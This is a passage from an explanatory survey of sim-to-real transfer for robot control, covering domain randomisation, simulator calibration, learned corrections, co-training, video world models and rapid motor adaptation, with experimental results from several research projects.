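Peng's team applied the same idea to physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a random target. They had hardly calibrated the simulator, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently when given the same commands.

The team compared a policy with memory, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier steps, against policies that saw only the present or the last few moments.

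| Policy | Success across simulated worlds | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in one world, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomised, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomised, sees the last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The first two policies differ only in randomisation, so comparing them is the fairest test of it. The difference between eight successes in twelve trials and none in ten is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few trials. The advantage of memory is less certain, though later experiments also found one.

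Peng and colleagues also trained policies with one property held fixed. Success on the real arm fell from 89 percent to 64 percent when they fixed the masses of the arm segments, 48 percent when they fixed the puck's friction, 29 percent when they fixed the time between actions, and 25 percent when they left out sensor noise. Timing, which engineers might easily overlook, seems to have mattered at least as much as friction on this robot.

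The policy also handled a change that nobody had simulated. When the researchers attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which made it slide differently, the arm still succeeded in 91 percent of trials.

### OpenAI's robot hand

A year later, the AI company OpenAI tried a much harder task. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints to turn a block until it matched a target orientation, after which the hand received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

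The researchers first calibrated the simulator, then varied its parameters around the calibrated values. They changed the block's size by up to 5 percent, its friction by up to 30 percent and its mass by up to 50 percent. They also added rough imitations of things the simulator lacked, including play in the gears, delays, tracking markers that briefly disappeared and small random pushes on the block. They withheld the hand's touch sensor readings from the policy because these depended on air pressure and temperature in ways that were too difficult to simulate.

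| Left out of training | Median targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Random physical properties | 2 |
| Imitations of missing effects | 2 |
| All of these | 0 |

The team ran ten trials for each policy, and the results varied widely. The full policy reached all 50 targets in one trial and only one target in another. The hand could do the task only with randomisation, but it still performed far worse than in simulation, where the same policy reached a median of 50 targets.

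Randomisation also lengthened training. Without it, a policy learned to turn the block in about 3 years of simulated experience, or an hour and a half of computing. Reaching the same level in the randomised worlds took about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours of computing.

### The Rubik's Cube and ranges that widen themselves

Choosing the ranges for the hand had taken months of trial and error on the real robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, also at OpenAI, automated that choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), using a method they called automatic domain randomisation.

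Training starts in one simulated world, with values measured on the real robot. From time to time, the program picks a property at random, sets it to the lowest or highest value currently allowed, and records how well the policy does. After enough of these tests, it averages the results and moves that limit a small step outwards if the policy did well, or inwards if it did badly. The policy always trains on the current ranges, so its worlds become more varied as it improves. By the end, the simulated cube was anywhere from 49 to 66 millimetres wide, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

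The researchers tested this on the old block task, using a modified hand and an updated simulator. The table gives the average number of targets reached.

| Policy | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as tested in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, ranges from 2018 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
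| Automatic ranges, much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth policies. The one trained on the 2018 ranges did slightly better in simulation but far worse on the real hand. The simulated test used those same ranges, so it measured how well each policy handled conditions the researchers had anticipated, and these evidently did not include those of the real hand.

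For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software worked out the solution and the hand had to carry it out. To simplify the tests, the researchers had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is about as difficult as solving a scrambled one. A full scramble took 43 successful steps (26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube). In ten trials with a special cube whose sensors measured how far each face had turned, the best policy got at least halfway six times and finished twice. When the system used cameras to measure the face turns too, it got halfway twice and never finished.

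Automatic ranges explained less of the success on the cube than on the block. With equal training, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 3.8 steps and the policy with the 2018 ranges averaged 1.8. Neither got halfway in any trial. The best policy trained for several months while the team kept improving the simulator and the software. In total, the project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

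The vision results were clearer evidence for randomisation. A vision network trained without it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees in real pictures. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in real pictures.

### What the theory guarantees

These experiments don't explain why training in thousands of inaccurate simulations should prepare a policy for the real world. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which it must. They treat the simulator as a set of M worlds, one of which matches reality exactly, although nobody knows which. Training draws each world with equal probability, and they assume it finds the policy with the highest possible average return.

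They then ask how much that policy loses compared with the best possible policy for the real world:

loss = J_real(best policy for the real world) − J_real(trained policy)

Unlike the performance gap, this loss compares two policies, both in the real world. The return here is the undiscounted sum of rewards over a run of H steps, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the loss can't be greater than H.

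The proof starts from a policy that uses the beginning of each run to find out which world it is in, then does whatever works best there. Suppose this policy loses at most C in any world. The trained policy has the highest average return of all policies, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses across all M worlds add up to at most MC. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in the real world alone is at most MC.

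What remains is to work out how small C can be. If every two worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the explorer can soon tell them apart, and the loss grows extremely slowly with the length of the run. If some worlds are nearly identical, Chen and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to

D √(M³ H log(MH))

The robot needs at most D steps, on average, to get from any situation to any other. Because of the square root, a run 100 times as long has a limit on the loss only a little over 10 times as high, so the possible loss per step falls to roughly a tenth. Some loss is unavoidable, because for any policy there is a set of worlds in which its loss is at least proportional to √(DMH).

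A policy that explores needs memory to use what it learns about which world it is in. Without memory, its worst-case loss can grow in proportion to the length of the run. In the grip example, a policy with memory could start gently and press harder if the object slipped, instead of applying 16.4 newtons to every object.

The robot hand provides some evidence for this. It reached a median of 13 targets when the policy had memory, but only 3.5 when it didn't. In simulation without randomisation, memory made no difference, presumably because the policy had only one simulated world to learn. The cube policy also seemed to adjust as it went. In simulation, it took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip and about 4 seconds for later ones, and it slowed again when Akkaya and colleagues erased its memory partway through.

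The guarantee has conditions that real robots often don't meet. The robot must always be able to recover, because otherwise D is infinite. Chen's team prove that without this condition the loss can be proportional to H. A hand that drops a cube on the floor can't pick it up again, so the proof doesn't cover OpenAI's experiments.

The guarantee also becomes very weak when many properties vary. For continuous ranges, the limit is inversely proportional to the probability that a random simulated world is close to the real one. If engineers sample ten independent properties evenly from their ranges and then double the width of every range, that probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the main term of the limit rises by at least as much. With the 95 properties of the puck experiment, the guarantee is practically useless, yet the arm succeeded in 89 percent of trials. The theory gives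 good reasons to use memory and ranges that include reality, but it doesn't explain how well the method works in practice.

### Ranges that miss and effects without a setting

Chen's proof assumes that the real world is one of the simulated ones. Hand-chosen ranges may not include the real values, and they can also become outdated. That probably happened when OpenAI modified its robot hand and the 2018 policy's average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0. Automatic widening reduces this risk, but it stops when the policy begins to perform poorly in simulation, whether or not the ranges include the real values.

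A miss doesn't always cause failure, as the packet of crisps showed. The cube policy also managed several turns and flips when the hand wore a rubber glove or had some fingers tied together, although the researchers did not measure how much worse it did.

The problem is harder when the simulator has no setting for what is missing. OpenAI's first robot hand sometimes failed because the edge of the block caught in a screw hole. The simulated hand had no screw holes, and no choice of friction or mass could add them. The real hand also never managed more than a few turns of a ball. Andrychowicz's team suggested that this may be because they had not varied the settings for rolling, or because a ball is more sensitive to small flaws such as the screw holes.

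Friction can be such an effect, because a simulator that draws one friction value for each run can't reproduce the patchy surfaces of the pushing experiments. Aljalbout and colleagues make a similar point about debris and uneven ground, which simulators either leave out or replace with simple random noise that lacks real patterns.

Engineers can add random pushes to stand in for effects the simulator leaves out. OpenAI did this in both projects. For the cube, it generated some of the disturbances with random neural networks, which took less computation than training an adversary. In the first project, adding the imitated effects raised the median from 2 targets to 13. But those effects also included delays and gear play, so the result doesn't show how much the pushes contributed.

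### Wide ranges or better measurements?

Because randomisation ranges can miss the robot's true values, making them very wide seems safe. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) tested whether wide ranges can replace measuring the robot. They trained policies to control a motor-driven pendulum and used a second simulator to stand in for reality. The pendulum in that simulator had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the engineers' initial guess was 1.0 for both.

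In some cases, the researchers first ran the "real" pendulum repeatedly with random motor commands and estimated its mass and length from the noisy readings. They then trained policies on either a single pair of values or a range of values. The table shows scores averaged over ten repetitions. All scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Measurement runs | Values used in training | Score |
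|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | Initial guess ± 50% | −764 |
| 0 | Everything from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |
| 50 | Estimate ± 50% | about −516 |

Ten measurement runs removed nearly all of the avoidable loss. Randomising from 0.3 to 3.0 barely reduced it, although that range included the true values. Rizvi and Tomar attribute this to training the policy to handle every plausible pendulum, which makes it mediocre with any particular one. The policy that grips every object with 16.4 newtons is mediocre for the same reason.

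Once the researchers had made any measurements, randomising around the estimate made the results worse. Even a range of 20 percent either way worsened them slightly but clearly. This is surprising because the estimates were still far from accurate after 50 runs, with a combined error in mass and length of 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess.

The experiment probably makes randomisation look worse than it is. All policies trained for the same number of steps, but OpenAI's robot hand needed about thirty times as much training experience with randomisation as without it, so the policies trained with wide ranges may not have finished learning. They also appear to have had no memory, which, according to Chen's theory, a policy needs to benefit from varied simulators. Randomisation did help when the real pendulum was even further from the initial guess and the researchers had made no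 measurements.

Other researchers have looked for a middle way, in which recordings from the real robot determine the ranges. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse methods that choose the distribution of worlds under which the recorded movements are most likely:

maximise Σ log E[ P_w(next state | state, action) ]

The sum runs over every recorded step, P_w is the probability of that step in world w, and E is the average over worlds drawn from the distribution. One such method, DROPO, transferred better in standard tests than evenly spread ranges set without the recordings.

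Fickinger and colleagues prove that with enough recordings, the best distribution narrows to the real robot's true values, leaving an accurate simulator and no randomisation. This agrees with the pendulum results because both cover only cases where some setting of the simulator can match reality exactly. The proof assumes that such a setting exists, and Rizvi and Tomar's two pendulums obeyed the same equations.

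A real robot has screw holes, worn gears and patchy friction that no simulator setting reproduces. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more valuable on real robots, and they cite two projects in support. In one, adapting the simulator to the task could work better than matching the robot's movements exactly. In the other, Valassakis and colleagues found that adding random forces during training worked about as well as more elaborate methods that adapt to the robot while it runs.

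Rizvi and Tomar therefore advise engineers to measure what they can and randomise only what remains uncertain. OpenAI had already done much the same in two projects with its robot hand, calibrating the simulated hand against the real one before randomising. For the second project, Akkaya's team reported that better calibration improved performance significantly. They saw no way to simulate the cube's internal friction and slightly elastic parts accurately, so they did little to calibrate it and relied on randomisation instead.

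## Making the simulator match the real robot

Domain randomisation trains a policy to tolerate the simulator's errors. Engineers can also use data from the real robot to reduce those errors. They can adjust the simulator's settings, add a learned correction, copy the robot's surroundings into it, or replace it with a neural network trained on real recordings. These methods differ a good deal in which errors they can remove.

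### System identification

System identification means measuring a real robot in order to set the simulator's parameters to match it. Some properties are easy to measure, such as the weight of a part. For those that aren't, such as the friction inside a joint, engineers usually work backwards from the robot's motion:

1. Run the real robot, and record the commands it receives and how it moves.
2. Start the simulated robot in the same state and give it the same commands.
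3. Measure how far the two motions differ.
4. Change the parameters to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

Aljalbout and colleagues call the measure in step 3 the offline replay error:

replay error = (1/T) Σ ‖ s_sim(t) − s_real(t) ‖²

Here T is the number of time steps, s_real(t) and s_sim(t) are the recorded and simulated states at step t, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. The simulated robot gets the recorded commands regardless of its current state, so nothing corrects its course and errors can build up during the replay. A low replay error is evidence of a good match only for the kinds of motion in the recording.

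The recording needs variety, because different parameters can produce the same motion. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a block that is hard to push may be heavy, rough or both. Suppose a push of 5 newtons accelerates a block at 1 metre per second squared. The block could weigh 2 kilograms with a friction coefficient of 0.15, or 1 kilogram with a coefficient of 0.41. A second push of 8 newtons would distinguish the two cases, because the heavier block would accelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared and the lighter one at 4.

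In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues applied this method to a small two-legged robot called Mini π. They removed one motor, fixed it to a table and attached a rod of known mass. Then they drove the motor through random mixtures of slow and fast swings while recording its angle and speed. They used these recordings to fit the motor's dry friction, damping and armature, which is the rotor's resistance to changes of speed.

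Their simulator was differentiable, which means it also calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The program can then adjust all the parameters at once to reduce the error, without trying values one by one. The team restarted each replay from the recorded state every four milliseconds so that accumulated errors wouldn't distort the fit. The method needs no torque sensors, which are expensive and absent from many robots.

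The fitted motor model's squared error was about an eighth of the default model's on recordings the team had not used for fitting. The team then ran an existing walking policy for seven seconds at a time on the real robot and in both simulations. The real robot and the simulated robot with fitted motors gradually drifted, while the simulated robot with default motors fell over.

Finally, they trained a new policy in each simulator and ran each policy ten times on the real robot. The policy from the default simulator walked 1.12 metres in the commanded direction and turned 109 degrees off course. The policy from the fitted simulator walked 1.64 metres and turned 27 degrees.

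The default simulator was a weak baseline, though. Its joints had no friction or damping, and the team used no randomisation with either policy. The experiment shows that fitting three numbers works far better than ignoring friction, but not whether fitting beats randomisation on a real robot.

Fitting can correct the values in a simulator's equations, but not the form of the equations. Suppose the real friction in a joint is 0.1 newton-metres plus another 0.05 for every radian per second of speed, while the simulator treats friction as constant. If engineers record the joint turning at 2 radians per second, they will fit a constant of 0.2. At 10 radians per second the real friction is 0.6, three times as much. Fitting to both speeds gives a compromise that is wrong at each. Rizvi and Tomar, whose pendulum results strongly favoured measurement, list gear play, delay and contact among the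 errors that fitting mass and length can't remove.

A neural network could learn the shape of the friction curve as well as its values. Kovalev and colleagues tried one for their motor, but the network's predictions were unreliable where they had little data, and collecting more risked damaging the motor.

### Learned models of motors

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) had earlier shown this working on a larger robot, ANYmal, which has four legs and is about the size of a medium dog. Its rigid limbs and good bearings behave much as textbook mechanics predicts, but its motors don't, because a command passes through several layers of software, the motor's own controller and a spring before it becomes torque at the joint. The team considered this chain nearly impossible to describe accurately with equations.

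They therefore recorded the real motors and trained a network, called an actuator net, to predict the torque the commands would produce. In every simulated time step, the network turned the policy's commands into torques for the 12 joints, and the simulator used ordinary mechanics to calculate how the robot moved. This hybrid simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and each policy trained in at most eleven hours on a single personal computer.

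The policies worked on the real robot without further training. One of them beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25 percent, and another got the robot back on its feet after a fall. At a range of commanded speeds, the robot's average speed was off by 2.2 percent, about 1.1 points more than in simulation. The robot also followed random commands more accurately and with less torque than it had under the best earlier controller, but the two controllers differed in almost every respect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the actuator net. The small difference between simulated and real speeds is better evidence that the motor model was accurate.

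ANYmal's joints measure torque accurately, which provided the training data for the network. Many robots can't measure torque accurately. An actuator net also corrects only the path from command to torque, so it doesn't help when the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

### Learned corrections for a humanoid

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) learned a correction without measuring torque. They trained policies in simulation to make the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 metres tall, imitate athletic movements from videos of people. They then ran these policies on the real robot and recorded its movements with motion-capture cameras. When they replayed the same commands in the simulator, the simulated robot moved differently from the real one.

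A second network then learned to change the commands so that the simulated robot would follow the recording:

next state = f( s, a + Δ(s, a) )

Here f is the simulator, s the current state, a the command and Δ the correction. The network's training also penalised large corrections. Suppose the simulated motors are too strong, so the simulated robot can make a jump that the real one can't. The network learns to weaken the commands to the legs, so the simulated jump fails too. The team then froze the correction, trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, and put the policy on the robot without the correction. This extra training was necessary because when they tried to work out better commands directly from the correction, the robot followed the movements less accurately than with no correction.

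They compared several methods by using one simulator to reproduce motions recorded in a second simulator, which stood in for the real robot. The table gives the average error in the position of the robot's body parts.

| Method | After 0.25 s | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.5 mm | 33.3 mm | 80.8 mm |
| Fitted parameters | 19.4 mm | 32.1 mm | 77.6 mm |
| Network that corrects predicted states | 24.4 mm | 36.5 mm | 68.1 mm |
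| Network that corrects commands (ASAP) | 19.9 mm | 26.8 mm | 37.9 mm |

Fitting parameters hardly helped, perhaps partly because the team tried only a limited set of values for the robot's mass, balance and motor settings. The network that corrected predicted states overfitted its recordings, and its errors grew as the replay went on. A bad correction can push the simulated robot into a situation that the recordings don't cover, which makes further corrections unreliable. Policies trained with this network completed only two-thirds of the hardest movements, while policies trained without any correction completed all of them.

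Collecting real data was much harder. The athletic movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke. The team estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded clips, so they settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is especially hard to model. On the real robot, the average error for a kick fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres. The error for a celebration by the basketball player LeBron James, which wasn't in the clips, fell from 159 to 112 millimetres.

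The correction therefore carried over to at least one new movement. But this evidence covers only two movements, and on the real robot Gao and colleagues compared ASAP only with the uncorrected policy, so it doesn't show whether ASAP would beat careful parameter fitting there. A correction to the commands can also reproduce only effects that some command could cause, so it can simulate a weak ankle but not a wet floor.

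### Rebuilding a real place

To reduce errors in the simulated surroundings, engineers can copy the real place into the simulator. One team did this by scanning cardboard obstacles to test wheeled robots. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the usual steps. Software reconstructs the shapes of objects from photographs taken at many angles, or estimates them from a single photograph using a model trained on similar objects. It must then determine which parts move and how, assign properties such as mass and friction, and generate realistic images from any viewpoint.

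This can remove many errors in shape, layout and appearance. Photographs show much less about how things behave. A full carton looks the same as an empty one, and a closed cupboard may not show which way its door opens. According to Aljalbout's team, the moving parts that current methods infer differ considerably from the real ones.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, measured how much such a reconstruction helped a wheeled robot with a broken axle. The robot had to drive a figure of eight over snow, mud and wet grass. It mapped the height of the ground with a depth camera and lidar, and its policy trained further in a simulator that used the map. A neural network also estimated the robot's physical properties from its recent motion. The network correctly estimated that the broken wheel, which was spinning freely, had almost no damping.

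The map was noisy and had gaps, so the full method generated many plausible versions of the ground and learned a correction for the remaining errors in the robot's motion.

| How the policy adapted | Success on rough ground |
|---|---|
| Further training on recorded driving only | 26% |
| Rebuilt ground and fitted properties | 52% |
| The same, with learned corrections to ground and motion | 70% |

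Each figure comes from 27 runs. The middle row combines two methods, so it doesn't show how much the rebuilt ground contributed by itself. The last row suggests that treating a reconstruction as exact makes it less useful.

### Training on simulated and real data together

Another approach is to leave the simulator roughly as it is and add real data to the training, which researchers call co-training. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested it on a robot arm in a kitchen and a humanoid at a table. The policies learned to imitate demonstrations, and training minimised

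loss = α · L_sim + (1 − α) · L_real

L_sim and L_real measure how badly the policy predicts the demonstrated actions in the simulated and the real data. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of simulated data in training.

People demonstrated each task 50 times on the real arm and 20 times on the real humanoid. The team then built simulated scenes by hand, using the same robot, goal and kinds of object but not copying the exact cup or counter. Software cut a small number of simulated demonstrations into pieces and adapted the pieces to new object positions, producing 10,000 demonstrations per task for the arm and 1,000 for the humanoid. The team also used an older collection of simulated kitchen tasks that wasn't designed for these experiments.

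| Training data | Average success on six real tasks |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% |
| Real and older simulated tasks | 76.8% |
| Real and similar simulated scenes | 81.1% |
| All three | 83.2% |

Success at closing a cabinet door rose from 10 to 100 percent, which accounts for 15 of the 38 points gained between the first row and the last. The average for the other five tasks still rose from 52 to 80 percent.

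Simulated data helped especially in situations missing from the real demonstrations. When the team removed every real demonstration with the object in the middle of the table and then tested the humanoid with the object there, it succeeded in 43 percent of trials. With simulated demonstrations that included that position, it succeeded in every trial.

The ratio of simulated to real data needed tuning. In a task with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, 99 percent simulated data worked best. An even split did worse, probably because the policy saw each real demonstration 50 times as often as each simulated one and learned those 20 too closely. But raising the simulated share towards 99.9 percent cut success from 95 to 60 percent, so even a very small amount of real data mattered a lot. It also helped to place the simulated camera roughly where the real one was. Without this alignment,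 success fell from 95 to 70 percent on the humanoid and from 67 to 56 percent on the arm.

Co-training leaves the simulator's errors in place. The policy learns what real images and movements are like from the real demonstrations, and the simulated ones add variety. Imitation probably also protects against simulator exploitation, because the policy copies demonstrations instead of searching for whatever scores highest. However, most of the tasks involved picking things up and putting them down. Maddukuri and colleagues expect more trouble with cloth and liquids, which simulators reproduce poorly, and suggest that world models might help.

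### World models in place of physics

A world model replaces the equations of a simulator with a neural network. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write what it learns as a probability:

p( next state, next observation, reward | state, action )

When a neural network generates the simulation, the state is the network's summary of what has happened so far, because a camera never shows everything. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber showed that a policy could train entirely inside such a simulation.

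To run a robot policy in a video world model, engineers start with a real image. The policy chooses its next movements, and the model generates a video of what should happen next. The policy then reacts to the generated video, and the cycle repeats. A person or another AI model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

A video model learns the effects of folding cloth or carpet friction from recordings, so engineers don't have to write equations for the cloth or measure the friction. But the video it generates can violate physics. For example, the gripper may miss an object and still be shown lifting it in the next frames. *ProWorld* (2026) calls this error an interaction hallucination. It inflates a policy's score in testing and would do more harm in training, where the policy would be rewarded for missing. The likely cause is again that the recordings contain too few failures.

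*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the problem on three tasks for two-armed robots. An ordinary world model's predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and it often showed the robot succeeding after a failed grasp. Additional training reduced the error to 7.1 points. The true rates came from a physics simulator, but *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found a similar bias in a small comparison with real robots, where both world models tested made tasks look easier than they were.

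Other tests from 2026 compared predicted success rates with those of real robots.

- *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a model trained on recordings of a robot that played with objects by itself. Across policies of widely varying quality, with 20 real runs each, the Pearson correlation was 0.88.
- *ProWorld* also predicts the robot's joint positions, which many policies need as well as images. With three policies and four tasks, the correlation was 0.95.
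- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 runs.

The highest of these figures comes from the easiest test. In that test, the world model received the movements each policy had made on the real robot and only had to generate the video. Those movements contain clues about what happened, since a robot that reaches for a cup twice probably missed it the first time. In the other two projects, the policy reacted to generated images, so one wrong image could lead to a wrong movement and then to more wrong images.

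The judge that decides whether a run succeeded can be wrong too. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* used the language model GPT-5 to decide which videos showed a success. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes the sensible precaution of checking the judge against 48 real runs that people had labelled.

The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) recommends using video world models to compare policies, but notes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones. The models may also rank an unfamiliar policy incorrectly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on known policies may misjudge one that reaches new situations or exploits a fault in the model. Training inside a world model tends to produce such policies, as does training in a physics simulator.

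### Does accuracy matter only where it changes the best action?

Many errors in a simulator are harmless. If a robot's task is to lift a box from a table onto a shelf, the simulator doesn't need to model how the box would slide across the floor. Some researchers conclude that accuracy matters only where an error would change which action is best. Aljalbout and colleagues cite two supporting projects, both of which used model predictive control. This kind of controller tries many short sequences of actions in a model, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then starts again.

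Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running figure, both simulated. When they scored the models' predictions across the whole range of possible situations, the scores had no clear relationship with how well a controller using the models performed. They then damaged a good model of the pole by adjusting only its last layer, about 1 percent of its weights. The model's average prediction score improved slightly, but the controller's reward fell from 176 to 98 because an error too small to affect the average changed the controller's choice at a critical moment.

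The team also trained models that gave more weight to situations close to the best known path. This improved control when there was little data. But if the training data lay too close to that path, control got worse, because the model didn't help once the pole strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance.

Guzman, Oliveira and Ramos (2022), in *Bayesian Optimisation for Robust Model Predictive Control under Model Parameter Uncertainty*, chose a model's parameters by the reward they produced rather than by how well they matched recorded motion. In a simulated reaching task, a damping value much higher than the true one worked better. It made the controller apply larger torques, so the arm moved faster, although it became unsteady near the target. The false value seems to have compensated for a controller that otherwise applied too little torque. In the project's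 only test on a real robot, where an arm had to reach a fixed point, the modelled arm lengths that produced the most reward were close to the true ones.

These results are good evidence against judging a simulator by its average accuracy. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), reports the same weak link between prediction accuracy and control performance in other work. The results are much weaker evidence that engineers can ignore a simulator's errors on actions other than the best ones. Training favors whatever works best in the simulator, so an error also matters if it makes a bad action look good. For example, a simulator that was accurate only for sensible gaits would still have rewarded the four-legged robot that learned to jitter its feet.

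The best action also depends on the task. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a model fitted closely to one task is often acceptable until the environment changes. For instance, the exaggerated damping that sped up reaching could easily make a robot spill a drink.

Engineers rarely know in advance which simulator errors will matter, which is one reason they revise the simulator after each test on the robot. Recordings from the new test cover the situations that the latest policy reaches, which earlier recordings may have missed.

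## Policies that adjust to the real world while they run

Engineers measure a robot, or rebuild its surroundings in a simulator, before the robot starts work. If the robot later picks up a load, damages a leg or walks onto ice, those measurements are out of date. Some policies therefore estimate the conditions from the robot's movements while they run. This works because the same command to a leg produces different movements on carpet, on ice and when the robot is carrying something heavy.

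A policy with memory may learn to use this evidence without special training, as OpenAI's robot hand seems to have done. Rapid motor adaptation, a 2021 method, trains a separate network to use the evidence.

### Rapid motor adaptation

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) apply the method to the Unitree A1, a fairly cheap four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. The policy uses only readings of the robot's joints, its tilt and which feet are touching the ground, with no camera. All the training happens in simulation, in two phases.

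The first phase uses privileged information, meaning facts that a simulator knows exactly but a real robot can't sense directly. There are 17 of them here: three numbers for the mass the robot carries and where it sits, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground under the feet. A small network called an encoder compresses them into a code of eight numbers, which the policy receives along with its ordinary readings:

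z = E(e)

a = π(s, a′, z)

Here e is the list of 17 facts, E is the encoder and z is the code. The policy π uses the robot's state s, its previous action a′ and the code z to choose the next action a. Reinforcement learning adjusts the encoder and the policy together, so the code comes to contain whatever helps the robot walk. This phase took about a day on a desktop computer.

The policy can't yet run on a real robot, because nobody can supply the 17 facts. In the second phase, the team trained another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the code from the last half second of motion, which is 50 states and actions. The simulator can calculate the correct code, so the module simply learns to minimise the squared error

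‖ẑ − z‖²

where ẑ is its estimate.

During this phase, the team gave the policy the module's own estimates of the code, which were useless at first. The module therefore also learned from motion that went wrong, experience it would need on a real robot. If the simulated robot had walked with the correct code, the module would have seen only good walking. On the A1, the policy chooses an action 100 times a second and the module updates the code about 10 times a second.

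The code contains less information than a full set of measurements would, which makes the module's task easier. A heavy load and weak motors can both make a robot sag, and if the same response works for both, the module doesn't have to distinguish between them. Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation, changing the conditions about once a second and letting them go slightly beyond the training ranges.

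| Policy | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Receives the correct code | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation, no code | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 facts themselves | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the module switched off | 52.1% |

The estimated code was almost as useful as the correct one. The team describes the policy trained with ordinary randomisation as very conservative, much like the policy that grips every object as if it were slippery.

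### Trials on the real A1

The real robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing. It crossed a patch of oiled plastic, with plastic wrapped around its feet, in 90 percent of runs. It crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 percent of trials and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70 percent, although it had never encountered stairs in training. In one run on the oil, two of the code's numbers changed when the robot began to slip. The robot recovered its normal rhythm with somewhat higher torque, and the two numbers stayed changed while the ground was slippery.

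With the module switched off, the robot mostly stayed upright under loads of more than 8 kilograms but didn't move forward. With the module on, it could carry up to 12 kilograms, which equals its own weight, even though the loads in simulation never exceeded 6 kilograms.

To avoid damaging the robot, the team compared the method on hardware with only the manufacturer's controller and the same policy with its module switched off, usually in five trials each. That policy had learned to rely on the code, so switching the module off isn't a fair substitute for domain randomisation. In simulation, the policy without its module also did worse than plain randomisation. The hardware trials are good evidence that this policy needed its module, but the evidence that adaptation beats randomisation comes from the simulator.

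### Later versions

Researchers have since adapted the method to two-legged robots, robot arms, and hands that rotate objects, according to *DexFormer* (2026). *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) first trains a policy to follow movements and then adds an adapter for changing conditions.

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, applied the idea to changes in the robot's own body. Their module needs only 0.4 seconds of motion to estimate physical quantities such as how far each joint can move and how much extra mass the body carries. They tested it on a Unitree Go2, restricting the front right leg through software and adding battery packs as loads. Each figure below comes from ten trials.

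| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 20% | 80% |
| Leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

With the leg restricted to 30 percent, the robot began to use it as a crutch, keeping it on the ground while the other front leg swung forward. The policy without adaptation did badly partly because it received a description of an undamaged, unloaded Go2. A policy trained with no description might have done better, so the table probably overstates the benefit of adaptation.

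Other policies, such as LocoFormer, have no separate module and read the history directly. Kumar and colleagues had tried this, but the gaits were unnatural and the larger policy could run only 10 times a second on the A1's computer. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a policy of this kind also did worse than one with a separate module. But that policy seems to have received the same short history as the module, and such policies usually use several seconds of history, so it is still unclear which approach is better.

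### Teachers and students

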